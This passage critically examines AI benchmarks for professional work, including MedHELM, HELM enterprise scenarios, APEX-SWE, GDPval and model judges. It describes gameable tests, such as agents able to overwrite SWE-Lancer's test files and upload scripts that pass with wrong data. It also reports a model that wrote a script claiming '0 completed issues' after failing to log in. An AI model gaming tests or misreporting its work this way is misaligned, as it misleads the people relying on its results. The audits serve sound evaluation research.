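The administrative average of about 0.6 also combines very different results. The models scored between 0.78 and 0.91 on deciding whether to refer a patient to a particular Stanford clinic, but between 0.19 and 0.35 on assigning billing codes to a hospital stay, where the measure penalises both missing and wrong codes. A hospital manager might reasonably have tried the models for referrals but not for billing codes, a distinction the average does not show.

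The paper also argues that general benchmarks can't reliably predict medical performance, because some models rank much lower on MedHELM. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from the 86th percentile on LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, to the 44th on MedHELM. But LM Arena ranked 224 models and MedHELM only nine, all fairly strong, so a model could drop many percentiles without performing any worse. Among the six models for which the paper gives both rankings, the difference is real but much less dramatic, with Gemini falling from fourth to sixth and o3-mini rising from fifth to second.

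### What the cost figures include

Testing one model on all 37 benchmarks cost between $805 and $1,850, assuming every answer was as long as the settings allowed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 15% less than DeepSeek R1 for a similar win rate. The saving was given as 40% in the preprint's abstract, but was about 13% based on the figures in its table.

Much of the money went to grading. Of the $805 spent on GPT-4o mini, $766 went to the jury and $39 to the model. DeepSeek R1's answers cost $892, about 23 times as much as GPT-4o mini's, but adding the jury's fees to both reduces the ratio to 2.3. A clinic using one of these models would pay for the answers but not the jury, so the totals badly understate how much cheaper the small model was. They also exclude the time of the clinician who checks the output, which may be the largest expense.

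### What a clinic would still need to know

A clinic could use MedHELM to choose which models to try for visit notes. Before relying on one, it would need to find out several things the scores don't cover.

- **The patient's record.** In ACI-Bench, the model sees one conversation and nothing else. The clinic needs to know whether the note would conflict with the medication list or last month's test results.
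- **Sign-off.** A clinician has to take responsibility for the note. The clinic needs to know how many notes its doctors would sign unchanged, and what they would correct in the rest.
- **Time.** The relevant figure is the minutes saved after reading and correcting the draft, compared with however the doctor writes notes now.
- **Harm.** The jury doesn't separate an omitted allergy from an omitted hobby by how badly each could hurt someone. The clinic needs to know which errors get past the doctor and what happens to patients as a result.

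MedHELM includes some safety tests. In one, models must find a mistake in a clinical note, and in another, they must spot made-up claims in an answer. But a model's skill at finding someone else's errors is weak evidence of how many it makes itself. Bedi and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't systematically test calibration, so the results don't show whether a model can identify cases it should hand to a person.

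The prompt for radiology summaries includes the sentence "This will not be used to diagnose or treat any patients", and the prompt for post-operative instructions has a similar reassurance. These are probably meant to prevent refusals, since some models in the first version had declined to answer sensitive medical questions. A hospital using the summaries for patient care couldn't honestly include that sentence, so it might get more refusals.

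MedHELM's results best support component claims, for instance that a model can turn a transcript into an organised note that other models rate highly, or answer a particular referral question correctly nine times out of ten. They partly support a work-product claim about visit notes, because the model writes a whole document from realistic material, but they don't show whether a clinician could use it. They don't support an occupational claim, because its task list leaves out much of what clinicians do and many of the listed tasks have no test.

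As with the heat-pump contract, a more direct test would fit the same format. MedHELM lets institutions add their own benchmarks, so a clinic could test models on its own visits, with the patient's record attached, and count the notes that a doctor signs after two minutes of editing. This could still be possible with HELM in maintenance mode, because MedHELM now has its own software package and describes itself as independently developed by several institutions.

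### HELM's benchmarks for finance, law, climate and cybersecurity

HELM has another extension for professional fields, but it started from public datasets rather than a list of what bankers or lawyers do. Zhang, Takeuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation*, assembled 25 datasets: ten for finance, seven for law, three for climate and sustainability, and five for cybersecurity. The team, mostly from IBM, looked for open datasets that covered a range of language tasks and industry uses, and excluded any without reference answers or with fewer than 100 test cases.

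The resulting scenarios use a field's texts and vocabulary, but only some of its tasks. CRFM's *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation*, a page in HELM's documentation, describes ten of them. In one, the model reads a headline about gold and decides whether it says the price is rising. In another, it reads the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and predicts whether the court found a violation. A few are closer to professional work, such as matching a description of a cyberattack to a standard list of techniques, though the model chooses from a short list of options.

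In the only climate scenario on that page, a model summarises claims from the web and is scored on how much its summary overlaps with a reference summary. The environmental agency's analyst could learn very little from this benchmark about briefings on heating subsidies, even though its name includes "climate".

Zhang and colleagues themselves call the tasks "mostly conventional". They aim to test how models handle specialised text, since a model that handles everyday language well may do poorly with an industry's terms. This aim is reasonable and supports component claims, but some simplifications make the tests less like the work. Where a dataset had more than 20 possible labels, the team kept only the most common ones, usually fewer than ten. For summaries, it chose shorter documents and cut off the ends of those that were still too long.

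The team tested 13 open models, including Meta's Llama 2 and IBM's own Granite, and different models led on different tasks. Not every score reflects skill with financial text. On a two-way classification of companies' earnings calls, eight of the 13 models scored exactly 0.411. A model that gave the same answer every time would get that score if the answer were right for about 57% of the calls.

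## Whether the score checks the whole work product

A test built from medical or financial texts is closer to professional work than a general quiz is, but its score may still cover only a small part of what the work has to produce. Developers usually describe a work benchmark only by its tasks, environment and metric, without describing the work itself. The four-field record from *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, by Yining Hua and colleagues, lets readers see which parts of the work a score leaves out.

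### The four fields

Hua and colleagues define knowledge work as labour in which knowledge is both the raw material and the output. Somebody else usually has to use that output, so in their view work is complete only when the next person or system can inspect it and build on it, and correct content may not be enough. The four fields of their record follow from this requirement.

| Field | Question it answers | Where it comes from |
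| --- | --- | --- |
| Represented activity | Which work does the benchmark represent? | Studies of how professions divide up work |
| Tested setting | Under what conditions does the model do the work? | Studies of how people rely on the materials, tools and colleagues around them |
| Required work product | What must the work leave for the next person or system? | Research on how groups coordinate and hand work to each other |
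| Evaluated result | Which part of the work product does the score check? | Validity theory, including Messick and Kane |

The activity needs its own field because the same task can belong to different jobs. Compiling a table of figures from reports could be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, and the two have different standards of success. O*NET's detailed work activities were too fine-grained to label benchmarks consistently, so Hua and colleagues sorted 12,464 O*NET task statements into 18 broader activities, such as analysis, advising, design and record-keeping. A clustering program proposed groups, and the team merged and renamed them by hand. Two independent reviewers who saw only examples recognised 15 and 16 of the 18 activities, and both matched all 18 once they had the definitions. The least clear boundary was between record-keeping and carrying out a prescribed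 procedure ("procedure-execution").

The tested setting covers the materials and tools the model receives, the role it plays, and the point in the workflow where it starts. The required work product includes any records the recipient needs. For example, an auditor can't follow a database update that leaves no log of what changed. Two benchmarks can represent the same activity but require different products, such as a number in one and a memo that a colleague can check in the other.

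### Evaluation gaps and scope boundaries

Comparing the last two fields usually reveals a requirement of the work that the score doesn't check. Whether this is a fault in the benchmark depends on where the requirement comes from. Hua and colleagues look for it first in the task materials, including the instructions and the reference solution, and then in what the developers claim to measure. An unchecked requirement that appears in either place is an *evaluation gap*, and the developers should add a check or make a narrower claim.

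Other requirements come only from an analyst's knowledge of the job. If one of these goes unchecked, the omission is a *scope boundary*. The score is still valid for what the developers claim, but it doesn't support wider conclusions about the work.

Suppose a benchmark's instructions require a source for every figure in a briefing, but its score covers only the figures. The missing check on sources is an evaluation gap. If the instructions don't mention sources and the benchmark is described only as a test of whether models extract figures correctly, the same omission is a scope boundary, although a manager using the briefing needs the sources just as much.

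The rule therefore lets developers remove some gaps by claiming less. Detailed instructions also create more requirements that the tests might miss. A benchmark with no gaps may check very little, so counting gaps is a poor way to compare benchmarks. The rule is more useful for deciding who has to act. Developers should repair gaps, but anyone who wants to draw conclusions beyond a scope boundary has to find other evidence.

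### A script that uploads the wrong users

*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example. Its benchmark tests whether models can do "economically valuable software engineering work". In half of the tasks, the Integration tasks, a model must build something that connects several services, such as a customer database and an email system. In the other half, it must find and repair faults in running software.

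One public Integration task gives the model a file of user records, users.csv, and asks for a Python script that uploads the file to a dated location in S3, Amazon's online file storage. The test uses a local imitation of S3. Hua and colleagues fill in the record as follows.

| Field | Entry for the upload task |
| --- | --- |
| Represented activity | Procedure-execution and record-keeping, with troubleshooting if something fails |
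| Tested setting | The local file, login details, documentation and a running storage service |
| Required work product | A working script and a stored file whose rows match users.csv |
| Evaluated result | Six tests of whether the script runs and leaves a non-empty, correctly formatted file in the right place |

None of the six tests compares the uploaded rows with users.csv. To see whether this matters, the team ran the public reference solution and three altered scripts through the tests, then added one check that compares the rows and ran all four again.

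| What the script uploads | Six original tests | With the added check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The contents of users.csv | Pass | Pass |
| Five dummy users | Pass | Fail |
| Only the first row of users.csv | Pass | Fail |
| All the users, with scrambled email addresses | Pass | Fail |

The instructions say to upload users.csv, so the missing check is a gap in the evaluation. A company that relied on the second altered script for its backups could lose all but one user record, even though the script got a perfect test result. Adding one line to the tests fixed the gap without changing the task.

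Kottamasu and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of problem. Software engineers with at least three years' experience wrote the tasks, and each task went through three stages of validation. One stage checked that the test suite "faithfully evaluates the request without reward hacking", meaning that a model couldn't pass by exploiting the tests. Another confirmed that a human-written solution passed every test. That shows the tests accept correct work, but finding out whether they also reject incorrect work requires running them on some.

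The benchmark also has rubrics, which a model judge applies to the code. The rubric for this task mentions reading users.csv, but it doesn't compare the rows either, and rubric scores don't count toward the leaderboard. Rubric and test results can differ widely for the same model. On the Integration tasks, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Instruct scored 75.0% on the rubrics but passed only 18.3% of the tasks.

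### The audit of 25 tasks

Hua and colleagues then examined the tests for all 25 public Integration tasks. For each task, they identified the main output and the source that determines what it should contain, such as a data file or the records in a ticketing system. They sorted the tasks by how much of the output's content the tests compare with the source.

| Level | What the tests compare with the source | Tasks |
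| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Everything in the main output that the source determines | 12 |
| Partial | Some of it | 10 |
| None | Nothing; they check only properties such as format, location or internal consistency | 3 |

In 13 of the 25 tasks, an output could contain wrong data and still pass. The team confirmed this for two of the tasks by running altered scripts, and judged the other 11 by reading the test code.

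In the second task they ran, the model has to archive support tickets and report how quickly staff resolved them. A script passes all 14 tests even though it never contacts the ticketing system, uploads a table with headings but no tickets, and reports that it archived zero tickets.

The tests for some other tasks have much smaller gaps. In one task, the script lists products from an online shop, and the tests don't check that each product's number appears on the same line as its title. The figure of 13 counts this gap and the empty archive equally, so it measures how often the tests could let wrong data pass but not how serious each gap is.

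Eleven of the 13 tasks with incomplete checks produce a collection of records, such as a table of tickets, while ten of the 12 with full checks produce a single record or value. This makes sense because a test can compare one ticket number with the right answer in one line of code, but checking a whole table requires working out what every row should contain. This is a problem for testing office work, where reports and spreadsheets usually contain many separate facts.

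The coding is fairly reliable for these tasks. Two of the authors coded all 25 independently and agreed on 21, a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (chance agreement would give 0). They settled the four disagreements, three in favour of the second coder, and used them to clarify their definitions. A third author then coded the tasks without seeing the earlier results and agreed on all 25. But because the definitions had been clarified on these same tasks, that agreement doesn't show how well they would work on new tasks.

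A larger uncertainty is how many models passed with wrong data. The audit shows only that they could have, because its altered scripts came from the researchers, not the models. Kottamasu and colleagues describe real failures of a similar kind. In one held-out task, GPT-5.1 Codex couldn't log in to a project-management system and eventually wrote a script that reported "0 completed issues". That script failed all six tests, but one that gave up in the same way on the ticket archive would have passed.

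The official scores come from 100 held-out Integration tasks, but the audit covers only the public ones, and the two sets may differ. Across both kinds of task, the eleven models averaged 40.7% on the public set and 27.9% on the held-out set, and every model did better on the public set. The share of held-out tasks with incomplete checks could therefore be higher or lower than 13 in 25.

### Similar errors in other agent benchmarks

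Other popular benchmarks also accept wrong work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, made a checklist from 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of their faults, then applied it to ten of them. The team, which includes HELM's Percy Liang, assessed *task validity*, which is whether an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability in question, and *outcome validity*, which is whether a passing result means that the agent succeeded.

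Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results, and eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design. The table lists four of the problems.

| Benchmark | Problem | Effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, airline customer service | In 38% of tasks the customer wants something the rules forbid, and an agent that does nothing passes | An agent that only returns empty replies scores 38%, more than one built on GPT-4o |
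| SWE-Lancer, programming | Agents can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent could score 100% without completing a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or its layout in memory | Scores overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites changed after the benchmark's release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | Scores understated one leading agent's performance by 28 points |

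The SWE-Lancer result shows that cheating was possible, but it is not evidence that any model on the leaderboard cheated. The KernelBench figure is stronger evidence of inflated scores because it comes from programs written by an AI system that had passed the original tests. All the figures describe the benchmarks as they were in 2025, and the developers may have fixed some of the problems since.

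KernelBench's tests, like those for the upload task, leave part of the required result unchecked. OSWorld's broken tests instead rejected correct work. The four-field record would probably not have revealed this problem, because the tests checked the right thing when the developers wrote them and would have looked complete in the record.

Models can now do some of this auditing. *Veritas* (2026) used a language model to read the program that scores each task and write answers it expected the program to score wrongly. The researchers counted a defect only after running such an answer and getting the predicted score. They confirmed defects in 27 of the 82 tasks they audited from Agents' Last Exam, another agent benchmark. The scoring program for one task, about gene activity, didn't penalise false positives, so a model could add genes that didn't belong without losing points.

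*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares each task's prompt with its tests, which is close to comparing the required work product with the evaluated result. Even a complete set of tests may rest on a faulty simulation, so *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines whether a benchmark's tools change its data as they should.

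### OfficeQA Pro and GDPval

A score based on final answers can be evidence about something it doesn't measure directly. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the data company Databricks, has 133 questions about US Treasury Bulletins, which run to 89,000 pages and span nearly a century. The benchmark is meant to test "end-to-end grounded reasoning", which means finding the right documents and drawing an answer from them.

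Hua and colleagues analysed one question that requires an inflation-adjusted comparison of national defence spending. The model has to find monthly figures reported in 1940 and 1953, combine them, and apply a consumer price figure from another source. The scoring compares only the final number with the reference answer. Hua and colleagues count the monthly totals and the price figure as task requirements, and the use of the Bulletins as part of the benchmark's claim, so they classify the missing checks on all three as evaluation gaps.

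These gaps seem less serious than the one in the upload task. A non-empty file in the right place is almost no evidence that its rows are correct, but a model is unlikely to get the right final number from the wrong monthly figures. Across the whole benchmark, leading models in March 2026 correctly answered fewer than 5% of the questions from memory, compared with an average of 34.1% with the documents, so most of the correct answers with documents probably depended on them.

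The bare number would still be a poor work product, because the Treasury often revised its statistics in later Bulletins and a colleague would need to know which issue each figure came from. Hua and colleagues suggest asking for the cited tables and extracted values along with the answer. The benchmark could then report how often a model is right and how often it is right with checkable evidence.

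Their third case comes from GDPval, where experts compare a model's work with a professional's. In the chosen task, the model acts as a federal grant manager and creates a tool for assessing applicants' risk. The prompt names the relevant federal regulations but doesn't supply them.

The public materials for this task also include a 54-point rubric, which covers presentation, length, topics and citations. The prompt requires a tool that works for every type of applicant, but the rubric has no item for this. The rubric also requires a yes/no question on every topic, even though the prompt makes an exception for conflicts of interest. These gaps in the rubric don't necessarily affect the expert comparisons, because an expert comparing two complete tools could notice either problem.

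In a real grants office, someone would also have to approve the tool, and the office would have to keep a record of the approval. GDPval's task doesn't include these steps and the benchmark isn't presented as a test of them, so they are outside its scope. A good result supports the claim that a model can produce a tool that experts rate highly, but not the larger claim that it can run a grant review.

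OfficeQA Pro and GDPval cover different parts of the work. The Databricks team criticises GDPval for supplying the documents a model needs, fewer than two per task on average, and for depending on human graders. Its own benchmark, OfficeQA Pro, requires much more searching but scores only a short answer, while GDPval asks for a complete document and has experts judge it. An analyst writing a briefing on heating subsidies has to find the sources and write the full document.

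### The record for a HELM summary

HELM describes a scenario by its task, domain and language, so its descriptions leave out much of the same information. The table fills in the four fields for one of HELM's news summarisation scenarios, CNN/DailyMail, and for a possible benchmark of the environmental agency's briefing. (Hua and colleagues don't analyse HELM. These entries are a new application of their fields, and the HELM column uses Liang and colleagues' description of the scenario.)

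| Field | HELM's CNN/DailyMail scenario | A benchmark for the agency's briefing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Represented activity | None stated | Analysis and advising |
| Tested setting | One news article, a few worked examples, no tools and one attempt | The bill, a way to search for studies, and the manager's question |
| Required work product | A short summary that keeps the article's main points, adds nothing unsupported and resembles the reference summary | A document that helps the manager decide about the bill, with a source for every figure |
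| Evaluated result | Similarity to the reference, automatic estimates of faithfulness to the article, amount of copying, bias, toxicity and speed | Should include whether the advice addresses the bill and whether the sources support the figures |

The activity is blank for HELM because summarising can be part of many kinds of work. Hua and colleagues list summarising as a common stand-in for analysis, but they argue that you can't tell which activity a component represents until somebody specifies how it will be used. A summary of an article about the Boston Marathon, as in HELM's published example, might be for a newspaper's home page or for a city official planning next year's security.

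The HELM scenario doesn't check whether the article was the right one to read, whether the summary helps anyone make a decision, or whether a reader can trace its statements to their source. The scenario's instructions don't require any of these. Liang and colleagues listed "credibility/provenance" among the qualities that people want from AI systems, but they left it out of the metrics because measuring it requires a model with a particular structure. The missing provenance check is therefore a stated limit of HELM's scope, and the other two omissions are also limits of scope.

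Liang and colleagues don't claim that a high-scoring summary is ready to use. But they chose summarisation partly because users face the task directly, and they present their metrics as standing for what makes a system useful, so someone could argue that HELM's claim includes users' needs.

HELM may also have a small gap in how it evaluates summaries. Liang and colleagues write that a good summary avoids redundancy, but none of the listed metrics measures redundancy directly. Repetition would probably still lower a summary's score somewhat by making it less similar to the reference.

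HELM also reports summarisation results for only four of its seven metric categories: accuracy, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The developers reasonably left out robustness and fairness because they doubted that their usual alterations to the text would give valid results for long outputs.

Most of the unchecked requirements fall outside what HELM claims to measure. If a software company cited the HELM score to show that its model writes usable briefings, the company's claim would also cover the briefings' sources. Because HELM doesn't check sources, the score would leave a gap in the company's argument.

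### Objections to the record

The record shows what a benchmark checks, but not how well. Hua and colleagues deliberately leave out details like sample size and agreement between graders. This is a serious limit, because HELM's entry can truthfully include similarity to a reference summary even though that similarity was a poor guide to human raters' preferences. In GDPval, experts see the whole document, so the evaluated result looks nearly complete, but the record wouldn't show whether an expert had opened any of the citations. An unchecked requirement is a clear reason not to rely on the score for that requirement, but even a checked one needs evidence that the check works.

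The cases are also a narrow basis for judging whole benchmarks. Only the APEX-SWE analysis extends beyond one task, and it leaves out the tasks about faults in running software. Examining a single task matters less for OfficeQA Pro, which scores every question by its final answer. But the omissions in GDPval's rubric concern the instructions for one tool and may not recur in other tasks. Different people may fill in the fields differently. When a second author filled in the 12 fields for the three cases, seven entries agreed completely with the original and five agreed partly. With clearer definitions, a third author agreed completely on ten.

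No study has shown that developers who fill in the record build better benchmarks. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this and propose comparing developers who use the record with others who don't. Their main argument for it is that developers who name the activity will know what to check. For record-keeping, they say a product should preserve where the data came from and what changed in each field, which is what the upload tests missed. The argument is plausible, but a careful engineer could have found the same fault by reading the tests. It also depends on labelling the task as both record-keeping and procedure-execution, the two activities that reviewers found hardest to tell apart.

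The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who used their checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and uses the delay to extract information. The benchmark had counted this attack as successful if the pause command appeared anywhere in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. Correcting this removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points. The team also found that agents could reach a server that was meant to be off limits through an unintended shortcut, and closing it lowered success rates by 10%. A checklist can therefore help improve a benchmark, at least when the people who wrote the checklist apply it. But this is only indirect support for the four-field record, which lacks the checklist's detailed questions about test quality.

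A final objection is that a claim about one component of a task needs only a test of that component. Hua and colleagues agree, and add that isolating one step, such as finding documents, makes errors easier to diagnose. They also accept that a simple test can support a claim about work without checking the work product, if its scores have been shown to predict performance in that kind of work.

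## Who grades a work product, and how far the grades can be trusted

A benchmark that requires a complete work product can still give a misleading score if the grading is poor. Marking a briefing takes judgement, unlike marking a multiple-choice answer. The grader can be a program that counts shared words, a person who does the job, or another language model.

### Why word overlap fails on documents

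Exact match gives credit only if the answer is identical to the reference. It works when a question has one right answer and one natural way to write it, such as "B" or "1953". Word overlap gives partial credit, which helps with short answers that people might phrase slightly differently. Neither works well for documents, because two good briefings on the same bill may share no sentences.

Suppose the reference summary of a report is "The subsidy cut heating bills by a fifth." One model writes "The subsidy raised heating bills by a fifth", which shares seven of its eight words with the reference. Another writes "Households paid 20% less for warmth", which shares none. A simple measure of word overlap would give the false sentence 0.875 and the true one 0. The measures used in practice are more sophisticated, and longer texts produce less extreme scores, but a summary still scores higher for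 resembling one particular document.

When Liang and colleagues launched HELM in 2022, they compared overlap scores with human opinion. They paid online workers to judge summaries of articles from two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The workers marked whether everything in a summary followed from the article, then rated its relevance and coherence from 1 to 5. They judged summaries from models that had only received a prompt, summaries from models with extra training on the datasets, and the reference summaries.

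The overlap scores were misleading because they rewarded summaries that resembled the references, and the workers rated the references below the prompted models' summaries. In XSum, the reference is the article's opening sentence, which the dataset removes from the text given to the model. The reference can therefore contain facts that are missing from that text, and a model that imitates such references may write worse summaries but score higher.

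The raters were not editors or policy analysts, and they did not have to use the summaries to make a decision. Their ratings are good evidence that overlap was a poor measure, but only weak evidence that anyone could have used the summaries at work.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

In GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, people who work in the relevant occupation do the grading. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. An occupation met that condition if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This produced a list of 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges, whose workers together earn about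 $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. For each task, they supplied a request, often with reference files, and a finished version of the work. Every task then had at least three reviews, including one by someone in the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and its results come from those 220.

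In one task shown on Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster, *GDPval*, the model acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. It receives one document with the steps for reserving members' temporary accommodation and another with screenshots, and must produce a branded PDF guide for the rest of the team. Other tasks require spreadsheets, slides, engineering drawings or video. The published tasks would take a professional about seven hours on average according to the paper's cost analysis, or nine and a half according to its summary table. Half take five hours or less.

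This is much closer to a work product than anything in HELM, but it is still a small part of each job. The 220 tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks Patwardhan and colleagues count (14%). They leave out work that needs conversations with other people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The prompts also explain nearly everything. GPT-5 did worse when the team cut them to 42% of their original length on average, so that it had to find the right data and choose an approach itself.

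### How the experts compare work, and how often they agree

A grader from the relevant occupation sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranks the deliverables, and writes down the reasons. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For the main results, each model attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's version, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

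The grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but didn't change the style of the outputs, so a grader might have recognised OpenAI's models by their em dashes, Claude by its use of the first person, or Grok by its occasional references to itself by name.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues give each verdict a value *v*, which is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie:

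*agreement = 1 − |v₁ − v₂|*

The experts' average agreement was 71%. Two graders who picked winners by coin toss would average 50%, and a grader who called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%. The experts were slightly closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Some of their disagreement may be reasonable differences over style and emphasis, which colleagues also have.

Averaging over 1,980 comparisons removes much of the random disagreement among graders, but not a preference they share. Appearance clearly mattered to them, since GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when the team gave it a prompt made up mostly of instructions to check its layout and formatting. A client would care about broken formatting too, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the grading, but a higher win rate doesn't always mean better analysis.

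OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which receives the request, a rubric and the two deliverables. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. Agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. The grader couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, partly because it had no internet access. OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading.

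### From 47.6% to roughly 74%

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original results. Experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the professional's or better. Patwardhan and colleagues described this as "just over half" in the 2025 paper and corrected it to "just under half" in the conference version. The news site Axios made a stronger claim in its headline, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

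Several models on the 2026 poster have since passed 50%, and the best wins or ties roughly 74% of its comparisons with professionals. The poster presents blind expert comparison as the main method but doesn't say whether experts or the automated grader produced the updated figures.

The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher, but OpenAI has not reported GDPval results for all of them. It measured GPT-5.6 for a study of business use, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). It reported no GDPval result for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists its own version, GDPval-AA, in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Scores from different versions and graders may not be comparable, so anyone who quotes a GDPval score should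 name its source and grader.

### A win rate is not a share of usable work

The score comes from comparing each file with a professional's, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that 74% of the files were ready to use. A file can lose even if it is good, or win only because the professional's was worse. To find out how bad the losing files were, OpenAI asked other experts to rate the ones from GPT-5.

| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
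| --- | --- |
| Acceptable, but the professional's was better | about 48% |
| Bad or catastrophic | about 29% |
| Better than the professional's, contrary to the original verdict | about 23% |

(The 48% is what remains after the other two figures.)

GPT-5's win rate was 39%. If it lost the other 61% of comparisons and 29% of those losing files were unfit for use, then about 18% of all its files were unfit. Up to 82% might have been usable, assuming that every winning file was. The same files could therefore support a headline of "39%" for how often the model beat a professional or "82%" for how often someone could use its work. About 3% of the losses, or nearly 2% of all the files, were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. Those failures might matter more to an employer than either headline.

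Someone also has to find the bad files. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for a procedure in which an expert reviews the model's work and redoes it if it isn't good enough:

*expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time*

A professional needs 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 takes roughly four and a half minutes, about 90 times faster, but reviewing its work takes 109 minutes, and redoing 61% of the tasks adds an average of 246. The total is about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than having the professional do the work, and with GPT-4o the procedure would be slower than the professional alone. The estimate assumes that the expert redoes even acceptable work if it is worse than a professional's, which understates the time saved. It also leaves out the damage from any catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

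### Three tests of a model judge

GDPval's automated grader only chooses between two files. Other benchmarks ask model judges for a score, as HELM Capabilities does for WildBench and MedHELM does with its jury. An evaluator can then pick a passing score and report how many outputs reach it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tested whether the results would match what workers think.

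Lyu and Thompson used 45,796 ratings from an earlier survey of US workers who had reported experience in the relevant occupation. Each worker read AI-written responses to a task based on O*NET and rated how a manager would view them. On the nine-point scale, 1 means someone would have to start again, 7 means the response is just sufficient without edits, and 9 means it is excellent as it stands. Lyu and Thompson count 7 or more as acceptable.

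They then compared 33 judge configurations with the workers on 4,501 of these ratings. The configurations used models from six families with different prompts, and some had extra training on other ratings from the survey. Many are variations on the same model, so the 33 are not independent judges. Lyu and Thompson tested ordering, scale and averages separately.

| Property | What a good judge would do | What the audit found |
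| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering | Prefer the response that the worker rated higher | The median configuration did so 63% of the time and the best 66%, compared with 50% for guessing |
| Scale | Accept the same share of responses as the workers | The workers accepted 61.1%, and the judges between 3.0% and 97.9% |
| Averages | Agree with the workers about which occupations have mostly acceptable responses | The workers found a majority acceptable in 68.7% of 307 occupations, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.3% |

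(The ordering figures give half credit when a judge scores two responses equally.)

All 33 configurations ordered responses better than chance, but a simpler program nearly matched the best of them. It counted how often each word appeared in a response, gave rarer words more weight, and predicted the rating without seeing the task or the occupation. It chose the worker's preferred response 64% of the time. The comparison slightly favours this program, because it had learned from 36,649 of the survey's ratings and may have picked up the style of particular AI models. Even so, such a small lead over word counting is weak evidence that the configurations judge responses by what the job requires.

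### A perfect ranking with the wrong pass rate

A judge can rank work products in exactly the right order and still give them the wrong scores. For example, suppose a manager at the environmental agency rates four briefings on the nine-point scale, and two model judges rate the same briefings.

| Grader | Briefing 1 | Briefing 2 | Briefing 3 | Briefing 4 | Average | Share rated 7 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
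| Manager | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6.5 | 50% |
| Judge A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.25 | 0% |
| Judge B | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6.5 | 75% |

Both judges rank the briefings in the same order as the manager, but Judge A would report that none of them is usable. Judge B also gets the average right, but accepts a briefing that the manager would send back.

Real judges made both kinds of error. Claude Opus 4.7 scored responses 3.23 points lower than the workers did on average and accepted 3.0% of the responses. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with extra training was almost identical to Opus at ordering responses, but its scores were 4.4 points higher. The scores from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged only 0.12 points above the workers' scores, but it accepted 78.4% of responses because so many of its scores fell close to the threshold.

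Choosing a judge by how well it ranks is therefore a poor way to get an accurate pass rate. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly split the tasks in half, chose the best judge on one half and tested it on the other. The judge's pass rate was wrong by an average of 10.5 percentage points when they chose by ranking, compared with 5.8 points when they chose by pass rate. MedHELM's check of its jury, which adjusted for generosity, could not have detected this problem.

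### Better ordering, worse averages

Claims about occupations depend on averages over many tasks, and a judge can get worse at estimating those averages while getting better at ranking the responses to a single task. Lyu and Thompson found this with the Qwen judge when they switched from having it score one response at a time to showing it all the responses to a task together, along with examples that workers had rated. It then chose the better response 65.8% of the time, up from 59.6%, but the correlation between its averages for occupations and the workers' averages fell from 0.254 to 0.087. They found the same pattern on a second set of tasks, using criteria they had fixed in advance.

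A judge that sees the responses together may use the scale mainly to rank them. It might give the best response an 8 and the worst a 3 whether the whole set was good or bad. Such scores would help order the responses, but readers couldn't use them to tell an occupation where AI does well from one where it does badly. Lyu and Thompson's analysis of the scores fits this explanation, though they don't claim to have proved it. The result comes from only one model, and the others they tested showed no consistent effect on averages.

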